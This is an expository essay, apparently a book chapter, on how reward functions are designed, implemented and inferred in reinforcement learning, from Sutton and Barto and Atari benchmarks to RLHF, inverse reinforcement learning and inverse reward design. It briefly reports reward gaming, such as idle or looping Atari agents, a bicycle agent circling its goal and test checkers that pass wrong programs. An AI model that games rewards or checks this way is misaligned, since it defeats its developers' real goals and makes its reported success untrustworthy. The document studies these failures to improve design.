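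Sutton and Barto's examples are all about choosing rewards well. Researchers have rewarded a walking robot in proportion to its forward motion, and given a robot in a maze −1 for every step until it escapes. A chess program should get 1 for winning, −1 for losing and nothing for taking pieces, because otherwise it might learn to take pieces and lose the game. Samuel had tied his checkers program's scores to this kind of substitute for winning. On a strict reading of reward as a signal, taking pieces would be the task if it were rewarded, so the warning about chess makes sense only if the reward can fail to match what the designer wants.

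Another example is a robot that collects empty cans in an office. Each can brings a reward of 1. If the battery runs flat, somebody has to rescue and recharge the robot, and the reward is −3. Suppose that a search finds 2 cans on average unless the battery dies, that waiting for people to bring cans yields half a can, and that each search has an even chance of draining the battery one level, from high to low or from low to flat. With a discount factor of 0.9, a robot with a low battery should recharge if the penalty for a rescue is more than about 0.76, and keep searching if it is less. With a reward of −3, it recharges. If the designer had set the reward at −0.5, the robot would regularly run its battery flat, because a rescue would recharge it for only a small penalty.

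The designer has to decide beforehand how many cans a rescue is worth, while a learning robot finds this out one reward at a time. The reward of −3 for a rescue, like the weights in a quadratic cost, relates two things that have no common unit.

*The Alberta Plan for AI Research* (2022), a research programme in the same tradition, puts much more emphasis on the signal. Its agents learn to predict and control their input signals, "particularly a distinguished scalar signal called reward". Taken literally, this means the agents are meant to control the number itself, whereas the designer of the can-collecting robot cares about the number only because it stands for cans and rescues.

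### From the diagram to a program

In the 2000s, researchers wrote their agents and environments in incompatible software, which made it hard to reproduce each other's experiments. Tanner and White (2009) offered a standard interface, RL-Glue. They reprinted Sutton and Barto's diagram, with observations in place of states, and implemented its agent and environment as programs. The agent program contains the learning algorithm and chooses actions, while the environment program simulates the task and generates the observations and rewards. A third program runs the experiment and measures the agent's performance, and RL-Glue passes messages among the three.

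These programs could be written in different languages and communicate over a network. The reward was then literally a signal, a number that one program sent to another. In an annual competition that used RL-Glue, the organisers supplied environments and the entrants wrote agents, so the people who set the reward were usually not the ones whose programs learned from it. The idea for such software slightly predated the textbook, as Tanner, White and Sutton (2009) trace RL-Glue to RL-Interface, a 1996 project by Sutton and Juan Carlos Santamaria.

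Bellemare, Naddaf and colleagues (2012), in *The Arcade Learning Environment*, applied the same arrangement to games for the Atari 2600, a home console from 1977. They wanted tasks created by someone other than the experimenter, so that researchers could not design problems to suit their own methods. The agent sees the screen and chooses among 18 joystick actions. Its reward is typically the change in score since the last frame, so the undiscounted rewards add up to the final score minus the starting score.

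Several people help produce this reward. The game's makers decided decades earlier what earns points. A programmer then has to find where the console stores the score in its memory, as *A Comparison of learning algorithms on the Arcade Learning Environment* (2014) explains, and write a reward function for that game. *Revisiting the Arcade Learning Environment* (2017) reports that almost all agents for these games also rescale the reward. Some divide every reward by the size of the first nonzero reward, assuming that it is typical. Dividing by a constant can change how fast an algorithm learns, but not which policy is best.

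An error in this reward could be a programming mistake, such as reading the wrong part of the memory, or a mismatch between the score and the aim of the game. In Double Dunk, Journey Escape and Tennis, Bellemare and colleagues got their best result from a policy that did nothing, since an agent that doesn't play loses no points. They also had to limit the length of games, because an agent could make a game of Tennis last forever by never serving. *Revisiting the Arcade Learning Environment* describes agents that collect small rewards in a loop and ignore what a human player would take to be the main goal. The score is correct in all these cases, and it was enough for human players because they already knew they were meant to play.

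The environment also lets a researcher save the state of a game, try some moves, read the resulting rewards and go back. Bellemare and colleagues tested two search methods that plan this way. In Seaquest, one scored 5,132 points, while the best learner, which could not rewind, scored 665. At least one of the two methods beat all the learners and simple baselines in 49 of 55 games, although choosing an action took about 15 seconds on average. Rewinding gave the planner access to the game's rules as well as its scoring, so the gap does not measure the value of knowing the reward alone. The complete reward function was on the same computer in both experiments, but the learner received it one number at a time because the experimenters had chosen to study learning.

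### The step call

*OpenAI Gym* (Brockman, Cheung and colleagues, 2016) put Atari games, simulated robots, board games and the old cart and pole under one interface. An agent's code sends an action to a function called `step`, which returns an observation, a reward, a flag that marks the end of an episode and some extra information. In *Gymnasium*, Towers, Kwiatkowski and colleagues (2024) call Gym the de facto standard of its time and describe the successor they maintain.

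With this interface, a programmer states a new problem by writing an environment, and the reward function is a few lines of code inside it. *An Architecture for Unattended Containerized (Deep) Reinforcement Learning with Webots* (2024) describes a robot task with two reward functions, one that gives a reward at every step and one that gives it only at the end. A user can try a third by changing the code. The robot and its observations stay the same, but Gym's convention requires a new version number for any change to an environment, because results from before and after would not be comparable. A change to the reward function therefore counts as a change to the environment, as it does in the textbook's notation.

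Gymnasium also offers the same problem in a form that has a separate function for each part of the model. One of these is the reward function $R(s,a,s')$, which anyone can inspect and which, Towers and colleagues write, "is used to define the agent's task". In the usual form, `step` calculates $R(s,a,s')$ internally and returns only the resulting number after each action. The function and the number agree because the same code can produce both.

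The reward does not define the whole task, however, because the way an episode ends also matters. Towers and colleagues distinguish an episode that *terminates* because the task is over from one that an experimenter *truncates* because time has run out. Suppose the last reward is 1, the discount factor is 0.9 and the estimated value of the final state is 8. The learner should count the last step as worth 1 after termination, since no more reward can follow, but as $1 + 0.9 \times 8 = 8.2$ after truncation. In their example, a racing car receives the same rewards up to the finish line in either case. If the race terminates there, the car loses nothing by crashing just past the line, but if the episode is only truncated, it should drive as though it had to keep going.

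Gym standardised the environment but left users to build agents as they liked, a design decision that Brockman and colleagues headed "Environments, not agents". *Three Dogmas of Reinforcement Learning* (2024) criticises the field for putting more effort into modelling environments than agents, and lists the reward hypothesis as another of the field's dogmas. Gym made this focus on environments convenient but probably did not create it, since it already appears in Sutton and Barto's chapter.

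### What the policy takes as input

In the diagram, an arrow carries the reward to the agent. In the short example program that Brockman and colleagues print, `step` returns a reward along with each new observation. The program passes the observation, but not the reward, to the agent's `act` function, which chooses the next action.

An agent can learn from the reward at every step, or the training code can collect the rewards separately and use them later to compute an update. *Learning Manipulation under Physics Constraints with Visual Perception* (2019) has a similar division, with an `act` method that takes the state and an `update` method that takes the reward and the states before and after the action.

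So "the agent receives the reward" usually means that the training code receives it. The policy is a function from observations to actions, and most policies never take the reward as an input. As in the pole-balancing program, the reward affects them only through changes to their weights during training, so a trained policy can run where nobody computes a reward.

A programmer can make the reward an input to the policy by adding it to the observation. This may help when the reward reveals something hidden, as the bills did for the manager who could not see whether the machine was worn. The reward then has two separate uses, as evidence about the situation and as the quantity that training increases.

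### Scores for language models

A language model produces text one *token*, or word fragment, at a time. In MDP terms, the state is the prompt and the text so far, and the action is the next token. For a single answer to a single question, the transitions are trivial, because each chosen token is just added to the text. The environment otherwise supplies only the reward, usually one score for the finished answer.

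In *reinforcement learning from human feedback*, the score comes from a *reward model*, a second neural network trained on people's choices between answers. When a program can check the answers, developers can use that program instead, for instance to run the model's code on tests or verify a formal proof.

The score then determines how the training code changes the model. Let $\pi_\theta(y \mid x)$ be the probability that a model with weights $\theta$ gives answer $y$ to prompt $x$, let $R(x,y)$ be the score, and let $b$ be a typical score for comparison. The simplest update is

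$$\theta \leftarrow \theta + \alpha\,\big(R(x,y) - b\big)\,\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(y \mid x)$$

The gradient at the end is the direction to move the weights to make this answer more likely. The score determines how far they move and whether they move in that direction or the opposite one.

Suppose a model can give only two answers, A and B, and a single weight $\theta$ sets the log odds of A. At $\theta = 0$, each answer has a probability of 0.5. A scores 1 and B scores 0, with $b = 0.5$ and $\alpha = 1$. If the model answers A, the gradient and the score minus $b$ are both 0.5, so the weight rises by $0.5 \times 0.5 = 0.25$. If it answers B, both are −0.5, so the weight again rises by 0.25. Either way, the probability of A rises to about 0.56.

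The model never receives its score in this calculation, because its input is only text and the score is a multiplier in the training code. If an answer has 500 tokens, this update applies the same multiplier to all of them, including any false steps in an argument that happened to end well. The 1973 blackjack program assigned credit in the same crude way.

Some systems do let the model see results that also determine its score. A model that writes code may run it, read the error message and try again, and the developer may reward it if the final version passes its tests. The error message is an observation the model can use at once, while the reward changes the weights afterwards.

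Developers often describe this process in terms of motivation. In *Welcome to the Era of Experience*, Silver and Sutton (2025) quote a paper by the Chinese company DeepSeek, which says that when researchers provide a model with "the right incentives", it develops its own ways of solving problems. An employee who hears about a bonus can decide to work harder for it, but in the procedure above nobody offers the model anything. The training code makes some kinds of answer more likely after the model has given them. The update rule does not show whether a model trained this way comes to aim at high scores.

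The company that trains the model runs nearly everything on the environment's side of the boundary, including the prompts, the reward model and the checker. Errors can enter at several points. Raters may prefer a confident wrong answer to a hesitant right one, and a reward model that predicts their preferences perfectly will then reward the wrong answer. The reward model may also give a high score to an answer the raters would have rejected. The most likely fault in a checker is that its tests allow a wrong program to pass.

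### Rewards from consequences

In *Welcome to the Era of Experience*, published in April 2025, Sutton and David Silver, who led the work on the Go-playing program AlphaGo, object to how language models usually get their rewards. For example, an expert judges a cake recipe, but nobody bakes the cake. Silver and Sutton call this *human prejudgement* and contrast it with *grounded* rewards, which measure what happens after the agent acts. A health assistant's reward might depend on the user's resting heart rate and sleep, and a language tutor's on exam results. Physics World reports that Silver made a similar case at the 12th Heidelberg Laureate Forum, where he contrasted AI that takes in human data with AI that learns like a baby exploring its world.

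Silver and Sutton mainly argue that judging an agent's actions before seeing their results limits what it can learn. Suppose an expert reads two cake recipes and gives the familiar one 8 out of 10 and the strange one 5, while people who eat the cakes give them 6 and 9. An agent trained on the expert's scores will favour the familiar recipe however long it trains. As an example of learning without this limit, Silver and Sutton cite AlphaProof, a program that started with about a hundred thousand formal proofs written by people and generated a hundred million more by interacting with a proof checker. It reached silver-medal standard at the 2024 International Mathematical Olympiad.

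Such agents are less strictly limited than Silver and Sutton suggest when they write that these agents cannot go beyond existing human knowledge. An expert critic can approve a recipe that no expert would have invented. Their argument is strongest where experts reliably misjudge the consequences, as with the strange cake.

People can supply grounded rewards. Someone who eats a cake and says it was tasty supplies one because they are reporting a consequence, whereas the expert who approved the recipe does not. Whether a reward is grounded depends on what it measures, which leaves open who chooses the measure. Someone still has to decide that exam results will stand for knowing Spanish, and how many extra steps a day are worth an hour of lost sleep.

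Silver and Sutton propose to let the user guide that choice. A neural network would take in the agent's dealings with both the user and the environment and put out a single reward. If the user asks to get fitter, the network might combine heart rate, sleep and steps. The user's later satisfaction would then adjust the network. They describe this as optimisation on two levels, which one can write as

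$$\max_{w}\; U(\pi_w), \qquad \pi_w = \arg\max_{\pi}\; \mathbb{E}_\pi\Big[\sum_t \gamma^t\, r_w(t)\Big]$$

where $w$ stands for the weights of the reward network, $r_w(t)$ for the reward it computes at time $t$ and $U$ for the user's satisfaction with the resulting behaviour. This has the same form as the simulations by Singh, Lewis and Barto, with satisfaction in place of evolutionary fitness. The agent learns from a signal, and the user keeps revising the function behind it.

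Unlike the textbook's diagram, the proposal includes a way to use evidence to detect a wrong reward function. Silver and Sutton expect that people could often correct a bad reward step by step, as they do when they notice someone gaming a goal they have set, but add that nothing guarantees perfect alignment. How well this works depends on how soon users notice a problem. Someone who cooks a bad recipe will notice at dinner, but someone who follows a harmful training plan may feel satisfied for months, and during that time their feedback would strengthen the wrong reward.

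## Inferring the objective from behaviour or from a written reward

Silver and Sutton propose using a user's satisfaction to correct a reward function already in use. An older line of work starts with no reward function and tries to estimate one, usually from a person's behaviour. The objective belongs to that person, and an analyst or a machine has to infer it.

### Working back from a control law

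An engineer normally starts with a cost function and computes the control. Kalaba and Bellman (1963), in *An inverse problem in dynamic programming and automatic control*, posed the problem of inferring the cost function from the control. A year later Kalman analysed such a problem for linear systems like those of his regulator, asking for which cost functions a given control law is optimal.

Sometimes there are none. Take the plant $x' = x + u$ again, with a cost of $qx^2 + ru^2$ per step, and suppose we watch a controller that always applies $u = -kx$. Solving the Bellman equation for the weights instead of the control gives

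$$\frac{q}{r} = \frac{k^2}{1-k}$$

A gain of 0.618 gives a ratio of 1, which matches the equal weights used earlier. A gain of 1.5 gives −4.5, so one of the weights would have to be negative. A controller with this gain still steadies the plant, since it turns a deviation of 10 into −5, then 2.5, and so on. But a gain of 0.5 produces deviations of the same size with a third of the input, so a gain of 1.5 wastes input whatever the weights are.

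A controller's behaviour can therefore show that it is not optimal, but only because Kalman restricted the costs to quadratic ones. Without that restriction, every control law is optimal for at least one cost function, the one that is zero everywhere. Rawat and Rust (2026), in *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, trace a tradition of *inverse optimal control* from Kalman's paper to later studies of human and animal movement.

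### Harold Zurcher's bus engines

Harold Zurcher was superintendent of maintenance at the bus company in Madison, Wisconsin. Each month he decided whether to keep a bus's engine and repair parts as they failed, or replace it with one the company had rebuilt. The economist John Rust wanted to know what costs would make Zurcher's decisions optimal. Rust (1987), in *Optimal Replacement of GMC Bus Engines*, calls this the "inverse" of the usual replacement problem. He knew the decisions and had to infer the costs, which are given in Bellman's machine problem.

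Zurcher gave Rust maintenance records for 162 buses, from December 1974 to May 1985. Rust based his estimates on 104 of the buses, with 8,156 monthly observations. The state was the mileage since the last engine replacement. Rust knew what a replacement cost, but he had no figures for the costs of monthly maintenance or breakdowns. Part of these costs would not have been in any accounts, because they included Zurcher's sense of how much goodwill the company lost when a bus broke down.

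If mileage were all that mattered, the optimal policy would replace every engine at the same mileage. Zurcher had replaced engines at anything from about 82,000 to 387,000 miles. Rust therefore assumed that Zurcher knew things the records left out, such as a driver's report or a shortage of space in the workshop, and that these added a random amount to the cost of each option. Under a convenient assumption about the random amounts, the probability of replacement at mileage $x$ is

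$$P(\text{replace} \mid x) = \frac{e^{Q(x,\,\text{replace})}}{e^{Q(x,\,\text{replace})} + e^{Q(x,\,\text{keep})}}$$

where $Q$ is the value of each option, including its effect on later costs.

Rust's program started from a guess at the costs and solved the Bellman equation to get $Q$. It then calculated how probable Zurcher's decisions would be if the guess were right, adjusted the guess to make them more probable, and solved the equation again. With mileage divided into 90 intervals, each evaluation on the full set of records took about four minutes on an IBM PC.

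As with the regulator's weights, only the relative size of the costs can be inferred from decisions. Rust converted them into dollars using the known price of a replacement, which was \$9,499 for the newer buses. He estimated that Zurcher behaved as though the monthly cost of a newer bus rose by \$3.75 for every 5,000 miles, so a bus with 300,000 miles on its engine cost \$225 a month more than one with a fresh engine. The increase was only \$1.70 for a group of buses from 1975. This would explain why Zurcher replaced the newer engines about 57,600 miles earlier on average, although they cost about a quarter more to replace. But Rust had inferred these costs by finding the ones that would make Zurcher's decisions sensible, and without maintenance accounts he could not check whether the newer engines really became expensive faster.

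These figures also assume that Zurcher looked far ahead, with a discount factor of 0.9999 a month. If he had cared only about the current month, the same decisions would imply that costs rose by about \$126 for every 5,000 miles. Rust thought this implausible. His statistical tests also supported the view that Zurcher looked ahead, though the result for the 1975 buses was just short of significance at the usual 5 per cent level. *Was Harold Zurcher Myopic After All?* later repeated the tests with corrected data and got essentially the same results.

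The tests work only if the cost curve has a simple shape. When Rust allowed any curve, the far-sighted and short-sighted versions fitted the data exactly equally well. He could not tell from the decisions alone whether Zurcher was patient and faced slowly rising costs or was impatient and faced steeply rising ones.

Rust also had to choose among simple curves that fitted the data about equally well but disagreed at high mileages, where he had few observations. He showed Zurcher the replacement rates each curve implied and asked which best described Zurcher's own decisions. Zurcher picked the ones that levelled off at 7 or 8 per cent a month after 350,000 miles. Rust used this answer, which the maintenance records could not provide, to reject a curve whose replacement rate rose sharply at high mileages.

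### Inverse reinforcement learning

*Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent* (2026) credits Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at Berkeley, with introducing *inverse reinforcement learning* in 1998. Russell and Andrew Ng developed it in a 2000 paper. An inverse learner observes states and actions and looks for a reward function that would explain them.

According to Rawat and Rust, Ng and Russell wanted both to model how people and animals learn and to give artificial agents a usable reward. Many people can demonstrate how to scramble an egg, but nobody knows how to write a good reward function for it. A program could copy the demonstration, but Ng and Russell argued that a reward function is often a much shorter description of the behaviour. It can also apply to situations that the demonstrator never met. For example, if a road on a copied route closes, a preference for short, safe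 roads still helps a driver find another way.

Ng and Russell proposed choosing a reward function under which the expert's behaviour beats every alternative by a clear margin. But real demonstrations contain mistakes and reflect considerations the analyst has left out. Brian Ziebart and colleagues therefore developed a model in which better actions are more probable but not certain. Rawat and Rust show that this model is nearly the same as Rust's model of Zurcher, except that Rust attributed the randomness to things Zurcher could see and the analyst could not, while in Ziebart's model the choices themselves are random.

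On test data, Ziebart's method predicted nearly 80 per cent of the routes that Pittsburgh taxi drivers took. In the largest published application Rawat and Rust know of, Google Maps used 110 million trips to fit a reward function with 360 million parameters, and improved the quality of its routes by 16 to 24 per cent. A reward function can achieve such results without being the drivers' own, because many different functions produce the same routes.

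### Why behaviour does not fix the reward

A reward of zero everywhere makes every policy optimal, so it is consistent with any behaviour. An analyst can exclude it by requiring the observed policy to be strictly better than others, but this still leaves many rewards that nobody can tell apart by observing the behaviour.

Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*, described this family while working on a different problem. Designers often speed up learning by adding rewards for progress, which is called *shaping*, but this can go wrong. One program learning to ride a simulated bicycle got a reward for moving towards a goal and learned to ride in circles.

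To see which extra rewards are safe, choose any function $\Phi(s)$ of the state, called a *potential*, and add the following to the reward for each move from $s$ to $s'$:

$$F(s,s') = \gamma\,\Phi(s') - \Phi(s)$$

Over $T$ steps, the discounted additions come to

$$\sum_{t=0}^{T-1} \gamma^t \big[\gamma\,\Phi(s_{t+1}) - \Phi(s_t)\big] = \gamma^T \Phi(s_T) - \Phi(s_0)$$

All the potentials in between cancel, as the critic's predictions did in pole balancing. If $\Phi$ is bounded and $\gamma$ is below 1, the term $\gamma^T\Phi(s_T)$ goes to zero as $T$ grows. The return of every policy from $s_0$ therefore changes by the same amount, $-\Phi(s_0)$, and their ranking stays the same. The rider no longer benefits from riding in circles, because it loses on the way back whatever it gained by approaching the goal.

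*Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations* also proves a converse, that any other change to the rewards, except multiplying them all by a positive number, can make a worse policy look best in some MDP.

A designer can use the theorem to identify harmless hints, but it also implies that someone inferring a reward from optimal behaviour can't tell whether it includes such hints. If a good machine in the workshop has a potential of 10, a worn one has a potential of 0, and the discount factor is 0.9, the average addition to the reward for running a good machine is $0.9 \times 0.5 \times 10 - 10 = -5.5$.

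| State | Action | Original reward | Reward with the potential added |
|---|---|---|---|
| Good | Run | 0 | −5.5 |
| Worn | Run | −2 | −2 |
| Worn | Replace | −3 | 6 |

In the altered table, replacing a machine brings a profit and running a good one is the most expensive thing the workshop does. The best policy is still to replace a worn machine at once, so the owner's behaviour fits both tables.

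The choice between the two tables matters once the workshop changes. Suppose it buys sturdier machines that wear out only one time in ten. The owner should still replace a worn machine under the original table, but should keep it under the altered one, because replacing it earns the 6 once and then brings a long run of charges of 5.5. Recalculating the additions for the new machines would change the −5.5 to −1.9, and the potentials would still cancel. But an analyst who has inferred the table from behaviour doesn't know that part of the −5.5 depends on how fast machines wear. Rawat and Rust warn that a self-driving car with a reward inferred from city traffic could fail in the country for this reason.

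Partly random choices provide more information about the reward, but not enough to determine it. If the owner replaces a worn machine nine times in ten, an analyst could set the reward for replacing it at $\log 0.9$, or about −0.11, and the reward for keeping it at $\log 0.1$, or about −2.30. These rewards only encode how often the owner makes each choice, yet Rawat and Rust point out that such rewards always reproduce the observed choices perfectly in the standard model.

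Analysts get around this by using other information. They may assume they know the reward of one action in each state, as economists do when they give "buy nothing" a value of zero. If the assumption is wrong, the model still fits the behaviour already observed but may mispredict new behaviour. They can also watch the same person in two environments. Rawat and Rust cite a proof from 2021 that this determines the reward up to a constant, provided the environments differ enough in how actions lead to new states.

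In 2018, Justin Fu and colleagues built the potential into their method so that a neural network could learn it separately from the rest of the reward. After they disabled two legs of a simulated four-legged robot, a policy trained only to imitate the demonstrations failed completely, but one trained on the inferred reward learned to crawl. Their guarantee holds only if transitions are deterministic and the reward depends only on the state.

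Finding the one true reward may also be unnecessary. *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* (2022) lists the changes to a reward function that cannot be detected from each kind of data, so that a researcher can check whether those changes matter for a given use. *Efficient Inference for Inverse Reinforcement Learning and Dynamic Discrete Choice Models* (2025) notes that some quantities are the same for every reward that fits the observed choices. An analyst who needs only those quantities does not have to pick among the rewards.

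### A written reward as evidence

In *Inverse Reward Design*, Hadfield-Menell, Milli and colleagues (2017) argue that even an explicitly written reward function is only evidence of what its designer wants, and that a robot should interpret it in light of the situations the designer had in mind.

In their example, an engineer called Alice wants her robot to reach a target quickly and stay off the grass where possible. She expects it to encounter dirt paths and lawns, and her reward function works well on both. The robot then comes across lava, which she never considered. The reward function still gives lava some value, but Alice did not choose that value to reflect what she wants.

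Let $\tilde w$ be the weights in the reward that Alice wrote, and $w$ a guess at the weights she really wants. Let $\tilde\phi$ count the steps on each kind of terrain that the robot would take, on average, in the training environment if it followed $\tilde w$. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues assume that Alice is more likely to write a reward the better the resulting behaviour is by her true weights. Bayes' rule then gives

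$$P(w \mid \tilde w) \;\propto\; P(w)\, \frac{\exp(\beta\, w^\top \tilde\phi)}{Z(w)}$$

Here $P(w)$ is the robot's prior belief, and $\beta$ measures how good a designer the robot assumes Alice to be. The term $Z(w)$ sums the same exponential over every reward she could have written. The researchers approximate it because computing it is hard, as each of those rewards requires solving another planning problem.

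Suppose the robot can go round a lawn in 10 steps on dirt or cross it in 6 steps on grass. Alice's true reward is $-1$ for each step on dirt, and the robot assigns equal probability to $-1$ and $-3$ for each step on grass. She can write a reward that sends the robot round or one that sends it across, and she writes the first. Going round gives her a total true reward that is 8 higher than crossing if each step on grass is $-3$, and 4 lower if it is $-1$. With $\beta = 0.5$, she would write this reward with a probability of 0.98 in the first case and 0.12 in the second. The robot therefore assigns a probability of about 0.89 to a true reward of $-3$ for each step on grass.

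Neither route crosses any lava, so the number of lava steps in $\tilde\phi$ is zero and the weight on lava doesn't affect the calculation. The robot's belief about lava therefore doesn't change. A robot that followed the written reward literally would treat Alice's accidental zero weight on lava as deliberate.

The robot must also act on this uncertainty. Suppose a shortcut has 4 steps on dirt and 2 on lava, the long way is again 10 steps on dirt, and a step on lava is equally likely to be worth 10 or −10. The shortcut's expected return is −4 and the long way's is −10, so a robot that maximises expected reward will drive into the lava. But the shortcut could return −24. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues therefore combined the inference with risk-averse planning, which gives more weight to bad possibilities.

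"Inverse Reward Design" tested the method in Lavaland, a simulated grid of dirt, grass, targets and lava, where lava appeared only in the test maps and not in the training map. The robot that took the written reward literally went straight through the lava, while the robot that treated the reward as evidence of what the designer wanted went round it. In harder versions, the designer had not built a detector for lava, so the second robot had to work from raw sensor features, and it still avoided the new terrain. In another test, some cells looked like a target to one sensor and like grass to another. The literal robot headed for those cells, while the other robot went to a target on which both sensors agreed.

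The same caution would keep the robot off a new paved road, which is as unfamiliar as lava but would suit Alice well. *A Survey on Interactive Reinforcement Learning* (2021) describes an interactive version in which the system asks the user about the states it is most unsure of.

In the simulations by Singh, Lewis and Barto, the best reward differed from fitness because of the agents' limits, whereas Alice's written reward differs from the true one because of her mistakes. Unlike the workshop manager with the bills, the robot can read the whole function Alice wrote, but it still has to infer what she wants.

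### The model of the person

All these methods depend on an assumption about how a person's objective leads to choices. If that assumption is wrong, the analyst will attribute the person's mistakes to their goals. Rust's data already showed how easily this could happen, since high costs and a lack of foresight can lead to the same decisions.

The workshop example shows how large the error can be. With the original costs, running a worn machine is best for anyone whose discount factor is below 0.4, so a manager with a discount factor of 0.3 would never replace one. An observer who assumes a discount factor of 0.9 will conclude that a replacement must cost more than about 5.27, although it costs 3. If the observer uses that figure in a program that runs the workshop, the program will also keep worn machines. For an owner whose discount factor really is 0.9, this costs 20 from a worn start,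 whereas replacing machines promptly would cost 11.38. More records of the manager's decisions would not correct the error, because they would all fit the wrong explanation. The same objection applies to the reward models used in training language models.

One reply is to estimate the person's limitations together with the reward. Rawat and Rust cite a 2024 result that observing experts with different planning horizons can identify both their rewards and their discount factors. *Inverse Reinforcement Learning with State-Dependent Foresight for Human Decision-Making* (2026) lets foresight vary with the situation. Earlier work on imperfect people usually assumes that they behave in the same way throughout, but *Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent* considers a person who is still learning.

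Where a person's objective is obvious, an analyst can instead infer their beliefs from their behaviour. A 2025 study of professional tennis assumed that servers want to win the game, found that they did not make the best choices of where to serve, and attributed this to mistaken beliefs about which serves work. This approach does not help with a task like scrambling an egg, where the objective is unknown. Rawat and Rust wrote in August 2026 that there is still relatively little work on inferring rewards from people who are not fully rational, or on distinguishing an inability to optimise from false beliefs.

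An imperfect model of choice can still predict well. Rawat and Rust describe field experiments in which economists fitted a model to a control group and accurately predicted the treated group's behaviour. Such predictions are stronger evidence for a model than a good fit to old data, because the treatment changed the situation. They support using the model to predict the effects of similar changes.

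Inverse reward design needs a model of the designer instead. The model has to specify which rewards Alice could have written, how she expected the robot to respond to them, and which environments she had in mind. If it wrongly assumes that she tested her reward on maps with lava, the robot will treat the lack of a lava penalty as evidence that lava is harmless. *Simplifying Reward Design through Divide-and-Conquer* (2018) makes the designer's task easier by letting her write a separate reward for each training environment. The robot then infers a single objective from all of them. Alice no longer has to find one set of weights that works in every environment, but she still has to think of including a map with lava.

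## Can one scalar signal express every goal?

A person can write or infer a reward function for a goal only if some reward function can express that goal. Richard Sutton proposed in 2004 that all we mean by goals and purposes "can be well thought of as" maximising the expected sum of a single number that an agent receives. This claim is called the *reward hypothesis*. *Settling the Reward Hypothesis* (Bowling, Martin and colleagues, 2023) cites Sutton's web page and a 2017 lecture by the computer scientist Michael Littman. Bowling and colleagues credit both men with the wording in the slides for their conference talk.

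For the hypothesis to hold, every goal must meet several conditions. The agent gets only one number at a time, so a designer who cares about both speed and safety must combine them into a single number. The goal must also be expressible as a sum of amounts for separate steps, and where outcomes depend on chance, only the average total can matter. Profit from catalogues meets these conditions easily, because money adds up and a large firm can let good and bad seasons average out, but it is less clear that all goals do.

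### "Reward is enough"

Sutton also co-authored *Reward is enough* (Silver, Singh and colleagues, 2021), which makes a claim that is easy to confuse with the reward hypothesis. The paper proposes that intelligence and its abilities "can be understood as subserving the maximisation of reward". A footnote explains that the reward hypothesis is about whether rewards can represent all goals, while the paper's claim is about the abilities an agent would develop in pursuing any one reward.

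Silver and colleagues describe an agent that gets a reward of 1 for every round pebble it collects. To collect as many as possible, it might have to learn how tides move pebbles, persuade people to help, or set up a company. Collecting pebbles might require this kind of intelligence even if some other goals had no reward function. But hardly anyone wants that many pebbles, so the example doesn't show whether rewards can capture what people want. Even if every goal had a reward function, a learner might need far too much experience to become competent, and Silver and colleagues don't guarantee otherwise.

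Silver and colleagues' best evidence comes from games. The program AlphaZero learned Go with a reward only for winning or losing, yet it discovered new openings and learned to play safe when ahead. But a single number represents the goal of Go unusually well, and Silver and colleagues accept that such examples are much narrower than the situations animals face.

TechTalks' *Building artificial intelligence* (2021) calls Silver and colleagues' claim so vague that it is almost meaningless. This criticism is partly fair. Silver and colleagues acknowledge that any behaviour can in principle be encoded by choosing a reward to induce it, so finding a reward that fits a squirrel's behaviour confirms very little. Their stronger claim is that simple rewards are enough in a rich environment, which people could test by building such agents. Glukhov (2022), in *Reward is not enough*, traces the idea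 to radical behaviourism and to *Homo economicus*, the economist's model of a person who always maximises gain. Silver and colleagues had already distinguished their view from behaviourism by pointing out that their agents can build and use an internal state.

### A task that no Markov reward expresses

Testing the reward hypothesis requires a definition of a goal that does not mention reward. In *On the Expressivity of Markov Reward*, Abel, Dabney and colleagues (2021) separate the task a designer has in mind from how the designer conveys it to a learner, and treat reward as a way to convey the task. In their setting, the designer knows the environment, which is an MDP without its reward function, and can state a task in three ways.

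| Kind of task | What the designer states | What the reward must do |
|---|---|---|
| Acceptable policies | A set of policies that will do | Give each of them a higher value than every other policy |
| Order on policies | Which policies are better than which, perhaps leaving some pairs out | Give values in the same order |
| Order on trajectories | Which sequences of states and actions, of a fixed length, are better than which | Give returns in the same order |

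Values are measured from the starting state, and policies are deterministic. The reward must be *Markov*, meaning here that it depends only on the current state, the action and perhaps the next state. Abel and colleagues prove that each of the three kinds of task includes some that no such reward can express, and one small example is enough to show this for all three.

Suppose a van visits a north depot and a south depot in turn, and at each one the driver buys fuel from company A or company B. The owner wants to use both companies, so that the van can keep running if one fails. Two policies are acceptable: buying from A in the north and B in the south, or the reverse. The other two use the same company at both depots.

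The van's route does not depend on who sells the fuel. Let $x_N$ and $x_S$ be the discounted numbers of visits to the two depots, which are therefore the same for every policy. A policy that buys from company $a$ in the north and company $b$ in the south has the value

$$v(a,b) = x_N\, r(N,a) + x_S\, r(S,b)$$

Adding the values of the two acceptable policies gives

$$v(A,B) + v(B,A) = x_N\,[\,r(N,A)+r(N,B)\,] + x_S\,[\,r(S,A)+r(S,B)\,]$$

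The values of the two unacceptable policies, $v(A,A)$ and $v(B,B)$, have the same sum as the values of the two acceptable ones. If both acceptable policies were better than both unacceptable ones, their values would have a larger sum. So no reward function separates the two pairs, whatever the discount factor.

A set of acceptable policies is a simple order on policies, so the example also covers the second kind of task. It covers the third if, instead of policies, the owner ranks pairs of purchases, one at each depot.

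Abel and colleagues show that changing how actions affect transitions would not help. If both acceptable policies are optimal and the van reaches both depots, then both companies must be optimal choices at each depot. But in an MDP, whether an action is optimal in one state cannot depend on which optimal action the agent takes in another, so all four policies are optimal. In another of their examples, a robot on a grid should always move in the same direction, but any direction will do. If the robot may start in any square, all four directions must be optimal in every square, so a robot that keeps turning is also optimal.

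Relaxing a goal can make it possible to express with a reward. Suppose the owner objects only to buying from B at both depots. No reward can give the other three policies equal values that are higher than this policy's value, because the equation above would then make all four values equal. But a reward of 1 for every purchase from A and 0 for every purchase from B ranks all three above the fourth. The owner has to accept that this reward ranks buying everything from A highest.

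Other failures are less troubling. If the van never goes south, no reward can favour a policy of buying from A in the south over a policy of buying from B there. Both policies lead to the same purchases, so the owner seems to have no reason to care.

### Finding a reward when there is one

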